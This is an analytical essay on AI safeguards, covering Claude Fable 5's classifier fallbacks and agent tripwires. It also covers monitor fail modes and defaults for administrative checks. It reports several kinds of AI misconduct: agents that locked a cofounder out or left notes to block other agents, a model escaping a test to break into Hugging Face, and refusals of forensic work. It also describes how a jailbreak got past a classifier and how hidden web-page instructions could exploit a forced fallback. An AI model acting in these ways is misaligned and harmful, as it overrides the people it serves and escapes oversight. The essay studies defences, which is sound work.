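A developer can use a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic built one into Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. It released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted organizations that defend important software.

Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, describes what happens in the company's apps:

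1. The classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and memory.
2. If no classifier fires, Fable answers.
3. If one fires, the app sends the request to an Opus model. At launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.
4. A notice tells the user about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
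5. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

Opus has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback at all.

Developers who build Fable into their own software get a plain block unless they set up a fallback. The block arrives with status code 200, the web's code for success, and a field that gives the reason for stopping. A program that checks only for error codes could treat the refusal as a finished answer, much as Gemini CLI's check turned failures into approvals.

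For a single question, a fallback to a weaker model looks clearly better than a refusal. Anyone can choose Opus 4.8 from the menu, so a malicious user who reaches it through a fallback gains almost nothing. A legitimate user gets an answer, often a good one.

A stricter classifier is also justified when a fallback harms legitimate users much less than a refusal would. Here L is only the extra harm a malicious user can do with Fable's answer instead of Opus's. If L is still 1,000 times the harm of refusing a legitimate user (B), and a fallback does that user only a tenth as much harm as a refusal, the threshold drops from about 0.1% to about 0.01%. But for a drug designer who needs Fable's full ability, a fallback may be nearly as bad as a refusal, so the threshold should hardly move.

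### Launching with biology blocked

Anthropic set its classifiers to be very strict at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that many of them were harmless. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and the result could be catastrophic.
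2. Legitimate and malicious biology requests can look alike, and sophisticated actors know how to disguise theirs.
3. The classifier could not yet separate them precisely.
4. Waiting until it could would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

Therefore, it was better to release Fable with biology blocked and narrow the block later.

Premise 2 is easy to believe. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone reading only the request may be unable to tell what the toxin is for.

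The evidence for premise 1 is less direct. In its safety report on Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the company's higher risk threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The strongest single sign of danger came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the generalists were better. Even a tie would be worrying, though, because scarce expertise is one of the main barriers to making a novel weapon.

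Outsiders have had trouble checking this judgment. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a LessWrong post about the later Mythos 5.1, complains that Anthropic's assessment relies largely on subjective evidence and that the company has disclosed no independent assessment of it. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, finds a clear rise in biological capability across successive model generations. That rise makes the concern reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large L is.

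The broad block seems hard to fault compared with a delay, because biologists would have used Opus 4.8 in either case and everyone else got Fable sooner. But Anthropic had other options, such as having a program for vetted biologists ready at launch. Instead, it promised some of them access "in the coming weeks", and in September it announced the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program.

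### How many sessions the safeguards affected

According to Anthropic's launch post, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is a poor guide to the share of requests affected. Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that 5% means something very different for an agent that works for eight hours than for a person asking a question in a chat box.

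Suppose 5% of ten-request sessions have at least one fallback, and each request has the same independent chance of causing one. The chance per request is then about 0.5%, and an agent that makes 200 requests has a 64% chance of at least one fallback. In practice, flags cluster by subject, so an agent formatting spreadsheets might never trigger one, while an agent testing a network's defenses might do so within minutes.

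The average therefore hides large differences between users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model and that its fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench, a coding test. Users whose work resembled that test were paying for Fable but getting answers from Opus.

### The safety margin

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch.

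The margin is meant to catch harmful requests that the classifier underrates and to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and a dangerous one normally scores 80. A jailbreak that lowers the score by 25, to 55, gets past a classifier that blocks everything above 60 but not one that blocks everything above 40. The lower threshold also sends every harmless request scoring between 40 and 60 to the weaker model.

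The margin had its first public test within days, when researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it failed closed, suspending both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

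Anthropic argues that the jailbreak reached only into the safety margin. In its tests, Opus 4.8 and several other models found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless coding and debugging. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can do the same work, so the block directly prevents very little harm in this case. Its value must come from making more serious jailbreaks harder, but Anthropic does not estimate how much harder.

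### What changed in August and September

On August 7, about two months after launch, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. In the company's tests, it caused about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks than the old one.

The company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates allowed content from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail. It then asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. People could now use Fable to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

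In August, the 85% figure referred to biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, restates it as a fall in how often the classifiers fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. A virologist, whose questions are more advanced, may have noticed no change. The August announcement gives no miss rate for either classifier, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

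Cybersecurity safeguards changed in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Some requests that had counted as dangerous in June were now allowed, which didn't require the classifier to get better at telling attackers from defenders.

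### Defenders in the middle of an attack

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes how wrongful blocks hinder security teams. A model may refuse, for example, to untangle disguised malware or explain a working exploit. The analyst then has to do the work by hand, and during an attack that delay can be very harmful.

Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, but the model refused the forensic request. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself, which delayed its response. Hugging Face's business is hosting such models, and Bianco doubts that most organizations could have switched so quickly.

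The attacker, meanwhile, can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco concludes that caution in a defensive setting "often means erring in the attacker's favor". In terms of the cost rule, refusing a legitimate defender can do far more harm during an attack than at other times, and a classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for that.

The Hugging Face case is a good argument against refusals but a weaker one against fallbacks. The investigators got nothing from the first model and had to find a second one themselves. An automatic switch to a model that would read the evidence might have saved them time. Bianco recommends keeping a fallback ready or using a model that won't refuse.

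Bianco adds that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability, so defenders accept restrictions without getting much in return. If that is right, defenders lose little when Fable passes their request to another capable model, as long as that model answers. Attackers would also gain less from Fable, since they already have something nearly as good. If the gap is large, a fallback hurts defenders more but also denies more to attackers. Either way, a defender's strongest complaint is probably about lost time.

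Biologists had a similar but less urgent complaint. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic promoted Fable 5 at launch for drug discovery and scientific research, then faced a backlash for rerouting biology and chemistry questions. Most people who might have wanted the advertised ability could not use it.

### Access for people who prove who they are

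Anthropic responds to both groups by giving vetted users models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI does the reverse, applying stricter refusals to users it has flagged. Suppose 2% of requests for a certain exploit are malicious, and vetting keeps out 99% of the malicious senders and 10% of the legitimate ones. Among vetted users, about 0.02% of requests are then malicious. With L = 1,000B and a threshold of 0.1%, the model should refuse an anonymous sender and help a vetted one.

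Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, as of late 2026:

| Level | Work covered | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks on systems, exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
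| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must give its registration details and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, long-lived keys will not be allowed even at the Defense level. These security requirements make sense because a vetted account is worth stealing. Red Team applicants also need background checks and evidence of their work, such as security certifications or a redacted test report.

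Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data, but organizations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can avoid this for internal work. A security firm needs additional approval to use the program for clients, and it can't yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves. If an organization at one of the two higher levels exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit.

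Approval can be fast. In a case from before Fable's launch, described in the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), a researcher was blocked in the morning and approved about three hours later. The newsletter still calls the original block the right decision. It suggests that Anthropic may look for public work tied to a named organization, such as published research or talks. A student or self-taught newcomer would have less of this work to show.

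A two-day target also doesn't help someone who discovers a break-in tonight. The program answers Bianco's complaint for teams that applied before they needed it, though Anthropic warns that even they may still have some requests wrongly blocked. Biologists have a narrower route. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the Life Sciences Verification Program is for organizations doing their own research and development.

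### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, for requests about developing the most advanced language models. It covered work such as designing specialized chips or building the systems that train a model across many computers. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be dangerous and less well protected.

This safeguard gave no notice and did not switch models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original safety report, which lists ways to make Fable less effective at these tasks. The system could alter the user's prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of extra training. The user would get an answer, apparently from Fable at full strength. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer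 than 0.1% of organizations. (That estimate covers only the hidden safeguard and counts traffic, so it isn't a rival to the figure of 5% of sessions.)

Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the hidden safeguard "secret sabotage", and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same kind of research (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, though they were frustrating, and calls the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

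Anthropic reversed the decision by June 10, the day after launch, and apologized. Flagged requests about AI development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like those about biology and cybersecurity. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts Anthropic's right to restrict this work but calls the hidden version a serious mistake.

The company did have a security reason for hiding the safeguard. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and very few false positives. The company is right about probing, because if every flagged prompt produces a notice, an attacker can keep rewording the prompt until the notice stops appearing.

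But a hidden safeguard does more harm than a visible one each time it is wrong. Suppose an engineer asks for help with a new way of training a model, and the classifier mistakes it for something forbidden. If Fable refuses or visibly falls back, the engineer can reword the request, ask another model or do the work alone. If Fable quietly writes worse code, the engineer may spend a week on it, conclude that the idea doesn't work, and drop it. Say a visible fallback does 0.1B of harm to a wrongly flagged user and a silently weakened answer does 5B. The hidden safeguard would then need to make one-fiftieth as many mistakes to do no more harm in total.

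Mistakes in a hidden safeguard are also harder to correct. Saltzer's argument for refusing by default relied on people noticing refusals and complaining. Anthropic asks users to report wrongful blocks and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. Users can't report a block that they mistake for an ordinary bad answer, so outsiders would have difficulty checking the estimate of "very few false positives".

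The doubt can spread well beyond the 0.03% of traffic, because models give poor answers for many reasons, and users who know that some are deliberate have cause to suspect others. Users are best able to spot a weakened answer when they can test it quickly, for example by running the code. In biology, a test may take weeks in a laboratory. Weakening answers without telling users would therefore hinder a weapon maker most in biology, where it would also do the most damage to an honest researcher.

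Anthropic now also discourages probing by charging for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, including requests about biology and AI development. It says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Attackers then have to pay to find out what the classifiers block, but so do users whose legitimate requests are blocked by mistake.

### When an attacker can force the switch

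A visible fallback creates a different problem for AI agents. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger one. Suppose an agent running on Fable is comparing prices on several websites, and one page contains hidden instructions to send the user's saved passwords to a stranger. The page's author could add a passage about writing malware, which might trigger a classifier and cause Opus 4.8 to take over the conversation with the malicious instructions still in it. If Opus is easier to hijack, triggering the safeguard makes the attack more likely to succeed.

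How serious this is depends on how much the two models differ in resisting planted instructions. The difference seems to have been modest at launch. Anthropic's safety report describes Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents. But Mythos 5 got the best result up to then on one outside test of planted instructions, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have weakened protection, at least on that test. The gap may have grown since June, because Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an outside test of this kind, while cybersecurity requests still fall back to Opus 4.8.

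Scores from testing each model separately could also understate the risk. A model that takes over halfway through a task may misunderstand the plan it inherits, which could matter if the next step is to delete files or transfer money.

If users turn off automatic switching in the settings, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The weaker answer is better for someone asking about a lab result, who would find the pause a nuisance. A pause is probably safer when an agent has access to a bank account, provided somebody is there to notice it.

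## What should happen when an automatic stop on an AI agent fires or breaks?

Nick Bostrom used the word "tripwire" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for tests that shut an AI system down if they find signs of dangerous activity. On today's agents, the trigger for a pause or stop is usually more ordinary, such as an attempt to delete files outside the project folder.

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's orders to a new database, and it tries to delete the old table of 40,000 orders. The deletion may be the planned last step, or the agent may wrongly believe it has copied every order. The shop could respond to the attempt in several ways.

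| Response | If the deletion was right | If it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Almost no cost | The orders vanish, and someone may find out later |
| Alert a person | Someone reads a needless message | The orders vanish, but someone can look for a backup at once |
| Ask a person first | The agent waits for an answer | The orders survive if the person reads the question carefully |
| Refuse this one action | The old table stays, and the agent carries on | The orders survive unless the agent deletes them another way |
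| Pause the task | The move stands unfinished until someone resumes it | The orders survive, and the agent can't try again |
| Shut the agent down | Someone has to work out how far it got and start it again | The same, but any notes the agent hadn't saved are gone |

Strictly speaking, only the last two are tripwires. Each response does a different amount of harm after a false alarm, so each needs its own threshold. The shop might log any action with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful, refuse it above 0.1%, and pause the task only above 5%.

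Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode that combines a mild response with a firmer one. According to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, an unofficial guide, one check scans whatever the agent's tools return, such as a web page, for hostile content. If it finds any, it adds a warning to what the agent reads and lets the work continue. A separate classifier checks the agent's actions and can block them.

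### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before every command and every file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but concedes that users could not start a large task and walk away. If a task produces 200 requests and each takes ten seconds to read properly, the user spends more than half an hour on them, in intervals too short to use for anything else.

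Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the approval fatigue that follows, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarized Anthropic's post, reports that users approved 93% of requests and calls manual approval "security theater in practice".

The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only the harmful ones would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 7%, presumably often because the action was harmless but not what they wanted. To measure fatigue, someone would have to mix a few plainly bad actions, disabled so they can't do damage, into the requests and count how many people approve them.

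Claude Code users can avoid the requests with an option named "dangerously skip permissions", which lets the agent do anything without asking. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers choose it. If a safeguard annoys people into switching it off, it catches none of the harmful actions their agents take.

Users could also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage when the stop misses a harmful action. The sandbox doesn't make misses less likely, and someone has to configure it for each new tool. A task that needs the network or the rest of the computer also breaks the isolation.

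Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier that checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that most individual and team plans would use auto mode by default. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

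The classifier makes mistakes too. The guide *Claude Code auto mode permission classifier* reports that Anthropic measured a false-negative rate of 17%, so about one in six of the actions it should have blocked got through. A user who reads every request would probably do better, but a tired user who approves everything by reflex does far worse. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding rate for people, which we would need before deciding whether to replace them with a classifier.

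### False alarms over a long task

Suppose a tripwire fires on a fraction f of harmless steps, and its errors are independent. A harmless task of n steps then sets off at least one false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At a false-alarm rate of f = 0.5% per step, about 5% of harmless 10-step tasks, 39% of 100-step tasks and over 99% of 1,000-step tasks trigger at least one false alarm. If every alarm ends the task, a rate that would be excellent for a chat model makes an agent nearly useless for long work. For 90% of harmless 1,000-step tasks to finish without a false alarm, f has to be about 0.01%.

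Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. Claude Almanac describes the first as a fast filter that errs toward blocking, and puts its false-positive rate on real traffic at about 8.5%. If the whole system had that rate, 83% of harmless sessions with 20 actions would have at least one action blocked. The actual rate must be much lower. Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* reports that one team found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. If those sessions averaged 100 actions, the classifier blocked only about 0.1% of actions, counting both correct and mistaken blocks.

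Anthropic takes the 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. I don't think a count of denials can show that, because the count would be the same whether every denial was a mistake or every one prevented a disaster. Someone would have to read the transcripts and judge each denial.

The harm from a false alarm depends largely on what happens next. According to Anthropic, when auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Five false alarms would then delay a 1,000-step task five times, whereas a strict tripwire would stop it at the first.

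The disadvantage is that an agent trying to do something harmful also gets another try. If each new attempt had an independent 17% chance of slipping past the classifier, at least one of five attempts would succeed 61% of the time. Attempts at the same goal resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but it still makes sense to limit retries and then pause the task. The rule-based guard in *GuardianAgentBench* has such a limit.

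A person has to review each pause, so approval fatigue returns in a milder form. Suppose 1 step in 10,000 is harmful, and the tripwire catches 83% of harmful steps and fires on 0.5% of harmless ones. About 1 alarm in 61 would then be real, which is far better than asking for approval at every step, when only 1 request in 10,000 would involve a harmful step. But there would still be about 60 false alarms for each real one, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 40 in a row may not look hard at the next.

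### When the monitor is down

When the monitor is down, as in any outage, the operator can judge the risk only from the overall rate of harm. Two security tools for AI agents have opposite defaults for this case.

DefenseClaw, a tool from Cisco, checks a coding agent's prompts and tool calls by sending them to a separate program called the gateway. The May 2026 version of Cisco AI Defense's *Fail modes* distinguishes between a gateway that is unreachable, for example because it is restarting, and one that returns an unusable reply, such as a garbled one or one with no verdict. Each failure has its own setting, and both fail open by default, with a warning to the user.

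Cisco's reason for the first default is that disabling a developer's tool during a restart is worse than a brief gap in observation. Some rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose the gateway is down 0.1% of the time, 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a working gateway misses 17% of harmful actions, like Anthropic's classifier. Failing open then lets through about 1 harmful action per 10 million because of outages, while the gateway's ordinary misses let through about 170. Closing the gap during outages would hardly change the total. (The calculation assumes that outages happen at random, and an agent that can run commands on the same machine might be able to stop the gateway.)

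The second default is harder to defend. Cisco says an unusable reply probably means that someone has misconfigured the system, and that the operator should get a clear warning. Blocking "makes it impossible to ignore", which is an argument for failing closed, yet Cisco recommends leaving the setting open. Unlike a restart, which ends by itself within moments, a misconfiguration can last for weeks, and every action would go through unchecked during that time. DefenseClaw does write each such failure to a log file, but someone has to read the log to notice the problem.

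Cisco recommends stricter settings for some deployments:

| Where the agent runs | Unusable reply | Gateway unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's laptop, an automated build, or ordinary production for one customer | Allow | Allow |
| Strict production for one customer | Block | Allow |
| A regulated service that several customers share | Block | Block |

In the last row, the agent refuses to run if any part of the safeguard is broken, so Cisco advises alerting someone as soon as the gateway goes down.

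DefenseClaw also has an older setting for each coding agent, called "fail_mode", which inherits the value "closed" but has no effect on what happens when a check fails. Cisco labels it as a leftover in the settings editor, but an administrator who saw "closed" in the configuration file could reasonably believe that failed checks block actions, while every failed check let the action through.

The other tool is a plugin for Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from the security company Palo Alto Networks. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, as of March 2026, gives failing closed as the default. If a scan fails, what the plugin blocks depends on which check made the request:

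- A user's message never enters the conversation history.
- The plugin replaces the agent's reply with an apology and a request to try again.
- A tool call that the plugin can't scan doesn't run.
- If the failed scan was the one at the start of the agent's turn, the plugin blocks sensitive tools and any that write or edit files, and warns the agent to be extremely careful.

The last item is a good compromise if the other checks are off, because the agent can keep reading and planning and loses only the tools that could do lasting damage. The plugin also records the failure as a critical-severity block in its own category, "scan-failure", with every specific detection marked false, so someone reading the records later can tell an outage from a real attack.

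The plugin is stricter than DefenseClaw by default. But if an operator switches the plugin to fail open, the check at the start of the turn lets the message through without a warning, whereas DefenseClaw prints one.

The plugin doesn't allow an operator to combine failing closed with a mode that lets the model choose when to scan. If the model skips the scan during an outage, no scan fails, so the fail-closed default never applies. Failing closed therefore protects only the actions that somebody tries to check. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

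### Why stopping can do damage

Stopping is nearly always the cautious choice for a chat model, because ending a conversation partway leaves the world as it was. Stopping an agent is less reliably cautious, because the agent has usually changed something already.

In the shop example, if the tripwire pauses the agent when it has moved 25,000 of the 40,000 orders, staff who look in either database see an incomplete list. The warehouse's software reads the new database every few minutes, so the warehouse ships only the orders listed there. Worse, the agent may have locked the orders so that nobody could change them during the copying. If it pauses while holding the lock, the checkout page can't record new sales until somebody notices.

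Standard database techniques solve part of this problem. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does, and if the agent stops in the middle, the database discards the unfinished group. A lock can expire after, say, ten minutes unless the agent renews it. The agent can also keep the old table until a person has checked the new one, so that the irreversible step, deleting the old table, comes last. A database transaction can't undo an email or a bank transfer, which is a reason to put the strictest check just before those actions and looser checks elsewhere.

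Checkpoints help with false alarms as well. A checkpoint is a saved state from which the task can resume. Suppose again that false alarms hit 0.5% of steps, and that each one sends the agent back to the beginning. The expected number of steps needed to get through n in a row without an alarm is

((1 − f)⁻ⁿ − 1) / f.

For a 1,000-step task this is about 30,000 steps, thirty times the original length. If the same tripwire has the same error rate but there is a checkpoint after every 100 steps, each stretch takes about 130 steps on average. The whole task then takes about 1,300 steps, about a third longer than the original.

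Returning the agent to a checkpoint to try again assumes that the alarm happened by chance and probably won't recur. But a classifier that flags a particular command may well flag it every time, and the agent would keep returning to the same checkpoint. After two or three alarms at the same step, the system should refer the step to a person.

For some tasks, someone also needs to prepare a safe state in advance, so that nobody has to work out how to reach one during a pause. The shop, for example, could have a single command that releases all locks, switches both the checkout and the warehouse back to the old database, and transfers any orders that have come in since.

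Who should handle the cleanup depends on why the agent stopped. If it stopped only because the monitor went down, there is no particular reason to suspect the agent, so it can finish its current batch of orders, release its locks and wait. If a tripwire fired, the agent may be the problem, so an ordinary program with no model in it should restore the safe state. Letting the agent do this would give it a few more minutes of access when it may have been hijacked, and it could delete evidence under the guise of cleaning up. Operators therefore need a different stop procedure for each case.

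### Agents that locked out a cofounder

In November 2026, a startup's AI agents locked one of its cofounders out of the company's AI system for more than 24 hours, according to the LessWrong post *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026). The other cofounder, who posts on LessWrong as simeon_c, had published a first-hand account and followed it on November 22 with a theory of the cause.

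simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, blames the safeguards against misuse that developers train into models. Put as steps, the argument is:

1. Developers train models to hold out against persistent and highly sophisticated attempts to get forbidden help, for example with cyberattacks.
2. No human mind resists manipulation that well, and something close to paranoia may be the price of it.
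3. A model with this paranoia treats even legitimate users as enemies when their work comes near a forbidden subject.

So safeguards against misuse can make a model act against its own users.

Premise 1 is true. The other two are guesses based on one incident, as simeon_c more or less concedes by proposing experiments. One experiment would give agents tasks ranging from cybersecurity to unrelated subjects and measure how often they take drastic steps against the user. simeon_c predicts that the rate would rise steeply as the tasks get closer to cybersecurity.

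I would expect the same rise for a more ordinary reason. Revoking access is a normal part of security work, and models have read many descriptions of people doing it. An agent that mistakes its user for an intruder might be following the usual procedure for intruders. The experiment would be more informative if it also compared models with and without the trained safeguards, as another of simeon_c's proposals does. If both kinds lock users out equally often, the safeguards aren't causing the lockouts.

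simeon_c's current best guess is that developers should remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including classifiers that cut an agent off. For biology, they should keep the classifiers but remove what they have trained into the model. One proposed test is whether closed models (those that only their developers can run) are behind more than half of recent serious cyberattacks. If so, simeon_c thinks removing the safeguards trained into them would be an easy decision.

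That test uses the wrong measure. Suppose 1,000 attackers try closed models and the safeguards stop 900 of them, while another 50 attackers succeed with open models. Closed models then account for two thirds of the successful attacks, even though their safeguards prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have happened.

hadad draws a narrower conclusion, which seems to me much easier to accept. An agent may refuse, but it should not act against the person it works for. It should stop and tell the user why. Banning an account or calling the authorities can be appropriate in severe cases, but that is a decision for the company that provides the model. Besides lockouts, hadad's examples of "destructive refusals" include an agent that writes notes to prevent other agents from completing the task.

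The strongest argument for this rule is that third parties could exploit lockouts. If agents lock out users who appear to be doing something terrible, an attacker can shut a company down by making its administrator look guilty, for example with a planted file or a crafted email. If the agent only refuses, the company loses one task, but if it locks the administrator out, the company may lose everything that administrator runs.

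hadad also argues that training generalizes. A model that learns to sabotage users when it judges them to be in the wrong may apply the lesson more widely than its developers intended. This is plausible, though hadad offers no experiment. A third argument is that lockouts would rarely stop serious criminals, who can run their agents in isolated environments where there is nothing important to lock. And business customers won't tolerate outages of this kind, so they may move to less careful developers.

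Under the cost rule with L = 1,000B, an agent should refuse when the chance of harm is above about 0.1%. Now suppose a lockout does a legitimate user 100B more harm than a refusal. It would prevent a further 1,000B of harm by a malicious user, but it works on only one in ten of them because the rest have isolated their agents. The expected benefit is then 100B per malicious user, so a lockout is worth it only if the user is more likely than not to be malicious. The probability needed to justify a lockout can therefore be hundreds of times higher than the probability needed to justify a refusal.

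hadad imagines the same thing happening in a hospital. During routine maintenance on the medical records system, a safeguard fires by mistake, and the agent locks the system while doctors are in the middle of critical procedures. Arguing with it may not help, because developers train models to hold firm against pleas and special circumstances, which are just what an attacker would offer.

The example is frightening, but it also exposes a gap in the rule. Suppose the agent had switched the records to read-only for the maintenance and then refused to continue. It would have taken no action against anyone, but the doctors still couldn't have entered a prescription. They need the agent to leave the system in a usable state. A better rule might let an agent that refuses partway through undo its own changes, or hand over to a program that does, but forbid it from changing anyone else's access.

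Automatic lockouts are sometimes right. Banks freeze cards, and a company may well want to suspend an account that starts deleting backups at midnight. In those cases, people with the authority to do so wrote the rule beforehand, and the customer has a number to call. An agent that improvises a lockout lacks that authority, and the person it locks out has no one to call.

The simplest protection is to limit the agent's permissions, which doesn't rely on its judgment. Most agents don't need to change who can log in, so under Saltzer's principle of refusing by default they should start without that power. Where an agent does need it, the company can keep one administrator account that no agent can alter.

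## Who bears the cost of each error, and what justifies a default?

The startup whose agents locked out a cofounder had at least chosen to use those agents, but a customer at a ration shop has no say in what the fingerprint machine does when the network goes down.

| | Ration shop | Chat model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the default | The state government | The developer | The developer, or the company using the agent |
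| Who pays for a wrongful block | The household | The user, and anyone the user was trying to help | The user, and sometimes the user's customers |
| Who pays for a miss | Taxpayers, or the household whose grain was taken | Victims of the misuse, usually strangers | The user, or outsiders whom the agent harms |
| Who can see a wrongful block | The household and the dealer | The user, and the developer if someone reads the logs | The user, once the work is late |
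| Who can see a miss | An auditor, or a household that finds its ration already collected | The malicious user, and the developer if monitoring catches it later | Whoever finds the damage |
| Who can appeal | The household, through channels few people use | The user, by reporting the block or applying for vetted access | The user, often by approving the action or changing a setting |

Nearly every row of the last column lists a company that runs its own agent. The company loses work if the safeguard is too strict and data if the safeguard is too lax, so it has good reason to weigh both errors. It has less reason to do so when someone else is harmed, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

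A chat model's developer bears only a small part of the harm from either error. It may lose a subscription when the model wrongly refuses a user, but serious misuse can bring lawsuits and government restrictions. A developer protecting itself will therefore probably make its model refuse too many requests on dangerous subjects.

At a ration shop, a lax check can hurt the same poor households as a strict one. If a dealer records a sale in a customer's name and sells her grain to someone else, the records show her ration as already collected when she arrives. Taxpayers bear the loss only when no real person was entitled to the grain, as with a fake card.

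### Why those who pay most complain least

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burden of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. A woman whose ration card has no linked Aadhaar number has to find out what is wrong, lose a day's wages traveling to a government office, and put up with being treated as a suspected fraud. If she appeals, she has to go through all of this again.

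These burdens fall hardest on people who are already struggling. *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (Christensen et al., 2020) argues that poverty, illness and old age reduce the mental resources people need to deal with officials. The same conditions also make people need help.

At a ration shop, a fingerprint check can fail because manual work has worn down a person's fingertips or leprosy has damaged them. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud's dissent in the Supreme Court of India's 2018 case on Aadhaar cites a report that 86,000 people with leprosy could lose benefits or services. The dissent also cites an example from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. Over three years, Indiana denied a million applications for health care, food stamps and cash benefits because a new system treated any mistake on the form as a "failure to cooperate".

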